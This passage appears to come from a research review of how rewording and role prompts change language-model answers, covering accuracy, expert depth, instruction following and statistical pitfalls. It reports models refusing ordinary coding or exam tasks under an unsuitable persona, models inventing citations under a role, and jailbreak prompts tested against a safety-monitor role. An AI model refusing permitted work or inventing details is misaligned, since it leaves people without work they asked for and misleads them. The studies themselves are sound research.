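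The most likely cause is the word "organism". A creature is usually an animal, but an organism can also be a plant or a microbe, and neither has legs or a head. The models may have responded sensibly to a slightly different request. By contrast, the rewording "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" kept the word "creature", and scores moved by only 0.5 points on average. Anyone measuring sensitivity to wording has to decide which rewordings keep the meaning, and that decision can change the measured effect severalfold.

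Changing a sentence's grammar can reword it while keeping nearly all its content words. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 policy statements in four ways, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or by recasting it to emphasise its object ("What the organizers of events should be able to request is…"). Four open-weight models (4 to 14 billion parameters) each rated their agreement with every version 30 times on a scale from 1 to 7, with random sampling.

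This design separates the effect of wording from that of sampling. In Gemma-3 4B and 12B, rewording a statement changed its rating more than sampling did, but less than switching to a different statement. For the 4B model, two ratings of the same sentence typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the kind of rewrite. The average ratings of two versions of a statement differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and those of two different statements by 2.1 to 2.3. For the 12B model, the difference between versions was slightly smaller, at 0.5 to 0.9 points.

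Even these rewrites aren't perfectly neutral. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" stresses the certificate, as if to rule out other documents, so a careful human reader might also rate it slightly differently.

### A limit on the effect, and its weakness

These measurements don't explain why a model reacts to changes that a person would ignore. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to look for an explanation. They treat the model as a function that takes a vector and returns the log probability of one particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option, and ask how much that output can change when the vector changes.

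Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors (hidden states) that the model computes at some layer for two wordings of a prompt, and let f(h) be the log probability that the remaining layers assign to the chosen token. The gradient ∇f(h₀) lists how fast f changes as each component of h₀ changes. If h₁ is close to h₀, a first-order Taylor expansion treats f as a straight line between them:

f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

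The dot product on the right equals the length of the gradient, times the distance between the two hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the step from h₀ to h₁. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the product of the two lengths sets a limit (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and Chu found that the distance between the hidden states of reworded prompts grows from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the gradient of a token's log-probability in the last layer had a length of 0.02, a value chosen for illustration, rewording could change that log-probability by at most 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 nats (natural-log units). Since e^1.4 is about 4, the token's probability could be multiplied or divided by up to about four, so a probability of 0.2 could rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.05.

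Liu and Chu argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, so those prompts can produce different outputs. In an image classifier, by contrast, the middle layers bring pictures of the same class closer together.

This argument gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the output changes by that much. The log probability changes by the full 1.4 nats only if the step from one hidden state to the other points exactly along the gradient. Llama 3.2 3B's vectors have about 3,000 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A step of length 70 in a random direction would therefore change the log probability by only about 0.03 nats, or the probability by about 3%. The step between two wordings isn't random, but we can't tell from its length alone how much it changes the answer.

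The straight-line approximation is also doubtful over such a distance. For a token that already has a probability of 0.5, a rise of 1.4 nats would give an impossible probability of 2, so the real function must curve well before that point. Where it curves, the true change can be smaller or larger than the formula predicts, and if it is larger, the formula no longer gives a limit. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

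The growth of the distance across layers doesn't prove much either. Each layer gives its own upper limit on the same final change, and only the lowest valid limit matters. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, and two vectors that grow longer can move apart even as the angle between them narrows.

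Liu and Chu also offer evidence beyond the formula, including a correlation between the average limit and PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of wording sensitivity. For each question, this score is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If 9 of 12 prompts get a right answer and 3 a wrong one, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, and the score is 0.41. Within each model family, a higher limit went with a higher score. But each family contained only two or three models, so the trend lines rest on very few points. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2.

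The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu ran a model on two wordings of a prompt, copied the hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the correct letter's log probability differed between wordings by an average of 2.49 nats without copying, a factor of 12 in probability. Copying a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66 nats, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73.

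This confirms that the hidden states carry the difference, though it could hardly have been anywhere else. Because copying removes the difference in every direction at once, it can't show whether the output depends on the distance between the states, as the theory requires, or on a few directions that affect the answer.

A similar difficulty affects the activation patching in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They copied activations from the run on an original statement into the run on its rewritten version, always at the last position of the prompt. Copying the outputs of middle and late layers did most to restore the original rating. Copying the last layer's output is guaranteed to restore it, because the model computes the next token from that vector alone. The success in the middle layers is more informative, because it shows that much of the effect of the wording has evidently reached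 the position where the model will answer by then.

Liu and Chu's comparison of different kinds of rewording may be more useful in practice than their formula. In most of their tests, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym leaves the other tokens intact. Liu and Chu write in their main text that shifting the positions of words matters more than replacing words, but they write the opposite in their appendix.

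### How a small shift changes an answer

A model's answer depends on which candidate is ahead, so the important quantity is the gap between the candidates, not the log probability of either one. Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible, and let m be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The softmax formula then simplifies to:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and m is A's logit minus B's. With greedy decoding, the model answers A if m is positive and B if it is negative. If m is 0.2, A has a probability of 55% and B has 45%. A rewording that lowers m by 0.3 makes it −0.1, which raises B's probability to 52.5% and changes the answer to B. When A starts further ahead, with m at 3, the same drop of 0.3 only lowers A's probability from 95% to 94%, and the model still answers A.

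Rounding errors can also reverse a near-tie, but usually only a very close one, because they change the logits so little. Rewording can reverse larger margins. Suppose rewordings shift the margin m up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A question with a margin of 0.2 would then get a different answer under about one rewording in three, and a question with a margin of 2 almost never would.

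A large change in log probability can be harmless if it leaves the margin between answers intact. For example, if a rewording makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "The", the letters A and B both lose probability, but the gap between them can stay the same. This probably accounts for a good deal of the change Liu and Chu measured. Some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others stop after the last option, which makes a bare letter a less natural reply. They found that the log probabilities of correct and incorrect letters changed by similar amounts, as we would expect if all the letters rose and fell together.

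The same flaw may explain the experiment's most surprising result, that in nine of 11 models the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did. Three of the templates also describe the model as a helpful or resourceful AI assistant, so the experiment's changes in wording include a mild role prompt.

Near-ties would explain several of the patterns in the larger surveys. Averages stay stable if rewording changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Gemma-2 was least consistent on GPQA, where its confidence was probably lowest. Larger models are steadier, perhaps because they have wider margins on the same questions. In a long answer, a single early near-tie can change the rest.

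This explanation is plausible, but neither Hua and colleagues nor Faghih and colleagues report margins for individual questions. A researcher could test it directly by recording each question's margin under the original wording, then checking whether the answers that change under rewording are mostly those with the smallest margins.

When two answers are nearly tied, greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of rewording a prompt, as it does the effect of changing the role, but sampling doesn't eliminate sensitivity to wording. Huang and colleagues averaged 30 sampled ratings for each sentence and still found shifts of half a point or more.

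### One case traced inside the model

Near-ties explain why a small push can change the answer, but not where the push comes from. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) looked for its source in a very simple task. He asked Llama 3.2 3B to count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten "apple"s separated by spaces. The model answered 14 in all ten runs with greedy decoding. Of four other phrasings of the instruction, two produced the correct answer, 10, and two produced 8.

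Venkatesh first checked whether the model represented the right count at all. For each layer, he trained a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting the count from the residual stream at the last position. The probes were almost perfect in the early and middle layers and still accurate at the end. He concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that a later computation overwrites it. However, a longer list makes a longer prompt, so the probes may have picked up the length of the prompt instead of the number of apples. Even if they did pick up a count, their accuracy doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

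He used the logit lens to find the later computation. This technique applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Under the original phrasing, 14 took the lead at layer 22 of 28 and lost it to 10 at layer 24. The feed-forward part of layer 26 put 14 back in the lead, and it stayed there.

If layer 26 were the whole explanation, the state that enters it ought to separate the phrasings that fail from those that succeed. It doesn't, as the values for each phrasing show (the names are Venkatesh's labels):

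| Phrasing | Leading number before layer 26 | Leading number after layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| how_many | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| list_first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At layer 26, 10 is in the lead for both the original and "how_many" phrasings, but only one of them ends in the right answer. For "tally" and "simple", 8 is in the lead, but only "tally" ends in the right answer. The last two layers must correct "tally", unless the logit lens is wrong about the earlier state, which is possible because it applies the final readout to a state that the readout isn't designed for.

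The size of a layer's effect doesn't determine the answer by itself either. Under the original phrasing, the feed-forward part of layer 26 shifted the gap between 14 and 10 by 1.75 logits in favour of 14. Under "how_many", it shifted the gap by 1.06 logits in the same direction, but 10 still won. Perhaps 10 had a larger lead before this shift under "how_many", so a similar shift put 14 ahead only under the original phrasing. Knowing which number was ahead isn't enough to confirm this without knowing the size of its lead.

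Layer 26 contributes to the error but does not fully account for it. When Venkatesh set the output of the layer's feed-forward part to zero, the gap moved 2.25 logits towards the correct answer, but the model's answer was still 14. When he replaced that output with its average from a different counting task, the model's answer was 11.

Changing the list itself worked better. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples, Llama 3.2 3B answered 10 every time, and layer 26 now suppressed 14. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 after the same changes. In its last layers, the correct answer, 10, stayed among the top five candidates but never ranked above 8. The 1B model counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word.

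Venkatesh therefore reports separate values for each phrasing instead of a single mechanism. He can say which layers moved the answer in the cases he ran, but he has no rule for which of the five phrasings succeed and which fail, so he would have to run a sixth to find out what it produces.

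## What role prompts change in a model's answers

Role prompts usually change how a model writes more than how often it is right. Researchers study their effects by giving a model the same tasks with and without a role. The results depend heavily on which outcome they measure, such as correct answers, expert detail, adherence to explicit instructions or refusals.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

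In the Wharton experiment of December 2025, Basil and colleagues tested six models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 science questions, and people with PhDs in the relevant field get only about 65% right. The second was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. With 25 tries per question, each GPQA score is an average over 4,950 answers.

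Expert roles mostly made no difference. On GPQA, no expert role reliably beat the prompt without a role in any model, and matching the expert to the subject didn't help. Answers to physics questions did not improve significantly with a physics, mathematics or economics expert role. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses.

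Roles that imply ignorance often lowered scores. Besides the young child, the researchers tried a layperson with no training in the subject and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". All three roles lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA, and the four-year-old role lowered GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored lower on MMLU-Pro with the layperson and four-year-old roles than with no role.

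Two results don't fit this pattern. The young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). On MMLU-Pro, five expert roles raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points, but no expert role significantly raised the score of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Basil and colleagues regard both results as quirks of particular models. With so many comparisons, chance could also have produced one or two large differences. Either way, a developer who chose an expert role for Gemini 2.0 Flash because of this test would have had no reason to keep it after upgrading to 2.5 Flash.

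*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, August 2025), a broader experiment, found more favorable results for expert roles. It tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of the tasks. The best results came from roles that another model wrote to suit each question, such as "expert in ancient history". With these roles, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. But narrower roles, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, made Gemma-2 27B worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only 11%. Fixed roles like "You are an expert in math", the kind people usually write, had no significant average effect, which agrees with the Wharton experiment.

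In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason reported that expert roles lowered accuracy. They wrote each role at three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150. They tested accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the short label and 66.3% with the long description. These figures seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B, one of six small open-weight models in the experiment.

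It is unclear how much of this loss reflects worse recall, because Hu and colleagues scored the models by comparing the log probabilities of the letters A to D. Hua and colleagues had found that, under this kind of scoring, a rewording could lower a capable model's score to the level of guessing even though its written answers stayed correct. Something similar may have happened to Llama-3.1-8B. With expert roles, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 46.3% overall, and from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

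For the social sciences, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant rather than an expert. The same description lowered the model's score on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only 6 points. It is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of economics. More probably, it distorted the probabilities of the answer letters, for example by making the model favour one letter regardless of the question. This explanation isn't certain, because Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples before each question, which should have made a single letter the natural reply.

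Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the same Llama and Qwen models but had them write out their answers, which software compared with the correct ones. For each model, expert roles did no significant harm on at least 78% of the tasks. This makes a general loss of knowledge less likely, but it doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, because the questions were different and the roles much shorter.

A role can also change accuracy by making a model more likely to choose one of the answers. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The test cases were 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 routine cases. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised its accuracy by about 20 points on the emergency cases and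 lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones.

The same roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. That shift alone could explain both results. Suppose 90 of 100 emergency-department patients need emergency care, but only 10 of 100 routine patients do. A model that starts choosing emergency care more often will correct many mistakes in the first group and make new ones in the second, even if its medical knowledge hasn't improved. Whether the role appears to help therefore depends on the mix of patients in the test.

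### Expert detail and explicit instructions

Exam questions don't cover much of what people want from a role, such as a plan or a report written as a specialist would write it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models on work of this kind. They searched two public collections of real conversations for those in which a user gave the model a role and then a substantial task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in whether they included the role. They discarded a pair if the version without the role still hinted at it or made no sense.

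Next, they added to both versions the same one to three constraints that software can check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. A language model then played the user and continued each conversation for three to five turns. This gave about 1,340 pairs for each model. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the answers using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The checklist came from the version without the role, so answers didn't earn points merely for sounding like the role.

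The pairing removes an important source of bias. In ordinary logs, people who assign roles may also ask harder questions, so simply comparing conversations with and without roles would mix the effect of the role with that of the task. The pairing doesn't control for the extra words a role adds to the request, because each role appears in only one phrasing. It also controls less well after the first turn, when the simulated user reacts to two different answers and the conversations become less alike.

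The table shows two of the outcomes that Ji and colleagues measured. Instruction following is the percentage of requests for which the model met every constraint. Expert depth is a score from 1 to 5 for reasoning that goes beyond a generic explanation, for example by setting priorities and noticing exceptions.

| Model | Instruction following, no role | Instruction following, with role | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, with role |
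|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

With a role prompt, instruction following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. Software checked the constraints, so the judge's preferences can't explain the fall, and adjusting for answer length hardly changed its size. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a "13th month" salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it broke the ban by adding text with four commas, which consisted of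 an introduction, an explanation and a note that the pattern contained no commas, "as per your instruction".

That example fits the general pattern. The losses were largest for constraints that apply throughout the text, such as banned words and word counts, and smaller for constraints on the outer structure, such as a title. When a model explains itself as a professional would, it has more chances to break a rule that applies to every sentence. It is odd, though, that eight very different models all scored between 52% and 60% with a role, after scoring between 75% and 89% without one. Perhaps certain constraints fail under a role almost regardless of the model, or perhaps rewriting the requests introduced some difference besides the role.

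Expert depth rose clearly in six of the models. In one example, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer was a generic prediction system. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

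Part of the gain in depth comes from longer answers. Among the Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points overall but 0.46 when Ji and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. The measured gain also depends on the judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, it was 0.35 points with Qwen3.5-397B as the judge and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. However, depth scores from three human annotators who used the same checklists correlated with the Qwen judge's at 0.84 to 0.89.

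Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers gained no depth from a role prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B's small gain was not statistically significant. Claude's score for producing complete and usable work fell from 4.05 to 3.82 with a role.

Experts also cite facts and figures, so a role might encourage a model to invent them. Ji and colleagues found that most models gave slightly more unsupported details with a role, but GPT-5.4 gave slightly fewer. Longer answers have more room for made-up statistics, and in the Qwen models the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

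Greater depth can make an answer harder to read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (May 2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 score six qualities of each answer from 1 to 5. In one condition, a search program and a language model together picked the most suitable of 38 detailed expert roles for each question. Compared with no role, this raised the average score for expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average of all six scores barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38, so looking only at that average would make the roles seem to have almost no effect.

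Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity is unsurprising. But a generic role such as "You are an expert economist" had milder versions of the same effects, and its answers scored 3.82 for depth and 4.72 for clarity. The effect of the selected roles on the average score also varied with the type of question. The score fell from 4.44 to 4.32 for questions that asked the model to explain a concept, and rose from 4.38 to 4.40 for requests for advice, a gain too small for a reader to notice. The results come from one older model, and Xiao and colleagues wrote the questions around the expert roles instead of taking them from real users.

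Hu and colleagues argue that expert roles improve what a model learns in post-training, such as following a format or adopting a tone, but impair its use of what it learns in pretraining, such as facts. Part of their evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised scores in five categories, including writing, with the largest gains in extracting information from a text (0.65) and in science and technology (0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

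These figures only weakly support the rule. Each category has only ten questions, so a single bad answer can change its average substantially. On a question about rolling two dice, a mathematician role cut Mistral-7B's mark from 9 to 1.5, enough to lower a category's average by 0.75. The rule also fails for Mistral-7B because expert roles lowered its marks in all eight categories, including writing and role-play.

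Even one adjective in a role can improve written work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) compares prompts that end with "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) with prompts that say "skilled" instead. Judges preferred the writing from the "world-class" prompts 61.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 74.4% for essays but only 54.4% for translations, which is within the range of chance. Both prompts name the same profession, so the adjective may work mainly as a request to try harder. Explicit requests for more effort also improved all four kinds of writing in the experiment.

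### Refusals and staying in character

A role can stop a model from attempting a task. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 tries per question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These refusals alone limited its score to at most 58%.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, came across a similar effect in July 2026. They gave 12 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with no role and with three biographical roles, each several paragraphs long. They ran every combination five times. Two of the roles were software engineers. The third was a research librarian called Linnea, whose biography didn't mention code. She was meant as a control, to show whether a long biography has an effect regardless of its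 content.

With the librarian role, the average share of tests that Opus's code passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67, while GPT-5.5's average barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. In 55 of 60 answers, Opus included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve answers scored zero because they contained no code, although every prompt asked for a complete code block. These twelve account for most of the drop, since the other 48 must have averaged about 0.84. GPT-5.5 gave no disclaimers and wrote code in every answer that wasn't cut off by the length limit.

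This result is exploratory because Salomon and colleagues decided what counted as a disclaimer only after they had seen the answers, although they had registered their hypotheses before the experiment. Five runs of one task also tend to produce similar answers, so 60 answers to 12 tasks are weaker evidence than 60 answers to different tasks. When the researchers allowed for this, the two models no longer differed significantly in how the roles affected their correctness (p = 0.12). The disclaimers are harder to attribute to chance, because they appeared in most of Opus's answers on every task and in none of GPT-5.5's. Still, the experiment covers only one unsuitable role and two models, which is too few to estimate how often such refusals happen.

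Roles can also make a model more willing to take part. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), a paper on language models as simulated participants in psychology experiments, reports that either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Both personas described personality traits, so it is unclear whether a bare name would have the same effect. The difference in refusals also makes the answers harder to compare. If a model refuses the more sensitive requests when it has no persona, the answers it does give cover easier cases than its answers with a persona.

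An example from Ji and colleagues shows the drawback of fewer refusals. A user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. The model refused without a role because the images didn't exist, but when given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study and included citations and institutional details that had no basis in the request.

Roles meant to increase refusals can work. Hu and colleagues tested a "safety monitor" role on 79 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The model refused 42 of them without a role, 49 with the label "You are a safety monitor" and 56 with a long description. The long description includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so part of its advantage probably comes from that instruction rather than from the role itself. Two models that DeepSeek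 had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 refused almost no harmful requests with or without the role.

### What can be predicted before a test

Professional roles change what a model emphasizes in fairly predictable ways. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (November 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed an AI tool that screens patients for clinical trials. Each model did this as 800 personas from four professions, such as oncology pharmacists and clinical investigators. The most common priority differed between professions, but for each profession it was the same in all three models. Without personas, GPT mostly prioritized checking eligibility completely, whichever profession it was standing in for.

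The strength of the effect was less consistent. Depending on the model, 80.5 to 100% of the simulated clinical investigators chose their profession's most common priority. No real pharmacists or investigators took part, so the agreement shows that the models share an idea of each profession's priorities, but not that the idea is right.

Tone and length are also fairly predictable, especially when the role describes them. In Salomon and colleagues' experiment, one role was Ron, a minimalist engineer whose biography says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. This role made Opus's answers 30% shorter and GPT-5.5's 25% shorter. The other engineer, Maya, likes to add structure and build for the long term, which implies longer code, but her biography doesn't mention length. Her role made Opus's answers 16% longer and left GPT-5.5's about the same length. Neither role improved the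 code's correctness, but there was little room for improvement because both models already passed nearly all the tests.

Naming a trait doesn't always control a model's decisions, however. Abdullahi and colleagues told medical models to act as either a bold or a cautious emergency physician. The 72-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT chose emergency care for 72% of patients when told to be cautious and 69% when told to be bold, but MedGemma-27B chose it more often when told to be bold (87%) than cautious (85%). The word "cautious" is ambiguous, because a cautious doctor might send more patients to hospital to be safe or might avoid drastic decisions.

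Predictions about how roles affect accuracy can be right on average and still be of little use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues expected models to score higher when given roles with more education or with expertise closer to the question. Across all models and tasks, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and each step closer to the subject raised it by 0.2 points. But for most individual tasks, the researchers found no significant link between how close the expertise was and the model's accuracy.

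Details irrelevant to the task can matter more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried 12 names and six favourite colours, with prompts such as "Your favorite color is green." The largest drop in accuracy was almost 30 points. The worst name or colour significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, usually lowering it. Looking only at the worst prompt overstates the typical effect, but names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average.

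Similar side effects occur in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (February 2026) reports that giving GPT-4o-mini a racial identity lowered its scores by up to 19%, though the identity was irrelevant to the tasks. DeepSeek V3's scores also changed considerably with the gender, race, religion and profession it was assigned.

Results from one model only roughly predict results from another. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some consistency by subject. Across all nine models, expert roles helped or made no difference in history, and did harm or made no difference in physics and engineering. But in the Wharton experiment, an effect found in one version of Gemini was absent in another, and the librarian role had very different effects on two leading models of the same period.

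Larger models were no less sensitive than smaller ones to irrelevant persona details such as names and colours. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by telling models that such details shouldn't affect the quality of their answers. They also tried having models answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Both methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, less sensitive, but tended to make the smaller models less accurate.

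## How to tell a role's effect from chance and wording

If a model gets a physics question right with "You are a physics expert" in front of it and wrong without, the difference between the two results is a sum:

difference = effect of the role + effect of its particular wording + chance

A single comparison shows only the combined effect of the role, its wording, and chance. To estimate each one separately, a researcher has to run each prompt several times, phrase each role in several ways, and include control roles that shouldn't matter for the task.

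### Chance in a single comparison

If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% and a researcher runs the question 25 times, the standard error (the typical distance between measured and true accuracy) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The difference between two prompts includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If the model gets 12 of 25 answers right with the plain prompt and 17 with the role, the 20-point gain could be due to chance, because two equally good prompts would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The gap would have to be about 30 points to pass the usual 5% threshold, meaning that equally good prompts would differ by that much less than 5% of the time.

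The Wharton experiment used 25 tries per question, so some of the large swings it found on individual questions would have occurred without any role effect. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on every question of a 198-question test under both prompts, the largest gap between prompts on a single question would typically be about 40 percentage points.

Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but the average also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), when a model gets half of 164 questions right, its score has a standard error of 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages, and the same method works for two prompts. If two prompts each get 100 of 200 questions right, treating the scores as unrelated gives the difference a standard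 error of 5 points. But if the results differ on only 20 questions, the other 180 cancel out, and the standard error is √20 / 200, or 2.2 points. Averaging several runs per question reduces the standard error further.

A simple way to check the whole procedure is to compare a prompt with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, between two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds significant differences in such comparisons more often than its threshold allows, its error bars are too narrow.

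### Chance in many comparisons

A 5% significance threshold allows one false alarm in 20 comparisons on average. Someone who tests ten roles on six models makes 60 comparisons and can expect three significant results even if no role has any effect. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, a difference has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2, so the researcher will miss more small real effects. Choosing one or two comparisons before running the experiment avoids much of this loss of sensitivity.

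The highest-scoring prompt in a large set is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality. Among 30 equally good prompts, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or 10 points on a test with a standard error of 5 points. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) develops a statistical correction for this bias.

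In practice, the prompts may differ a little in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case, which is simpler if the researcher compares all the candidates on fresh questions:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

The role that scores best in a test usually looks better than it is, because chance helped it win. If 30 roles have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each effect is measured with a standard error of 3 points, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. Only a tenth of their variance comes from real differences between roles. The best of 30 candidates is expected to score about 2.04 standard deviations above the average, and this multiple depends on the number of candidates. The winner will therefore look about 6.5 points better than the average role, but only about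 0.6 points of this is real. Testing the winner again on new questions would reveal most of the gap between its measured and real lead.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using nine open-weight models that are now old. The roles included 112 occupations, and most of the others were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Across the models, no role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher when the role's field matched the question's than when it didn't.

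In a test of 162 roles, picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy well above the score without a role. Chance can produce the same pattern, so the gain doesn't prove that every question has a role that suits it. If a fifth of the questions are close calls, on which every role has an independent 50% chance of success, each role gets about half of them right. Picking the best of the 162 roles for each question gets practically all of them right, which adds 10 percentage points to the total score even though no role is better than any other.

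To find out whether the right role could be predicted, Zheng and colleagues tried several automatic ways of selecting it on questions they had held back. One method picked the role most similar to the question, and another trained a small language model to predict which roles would succeed. Most methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse. Another of their classifiers identified a question's field correctly 78% of the time, so failure to recognise the subject doesn't explain these results. They conclude that the effects of roles may be largely random. It's safer to conclude that these methods could not predict the effects, since a better method might find a pattern they missed.

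### Several wordings for each role

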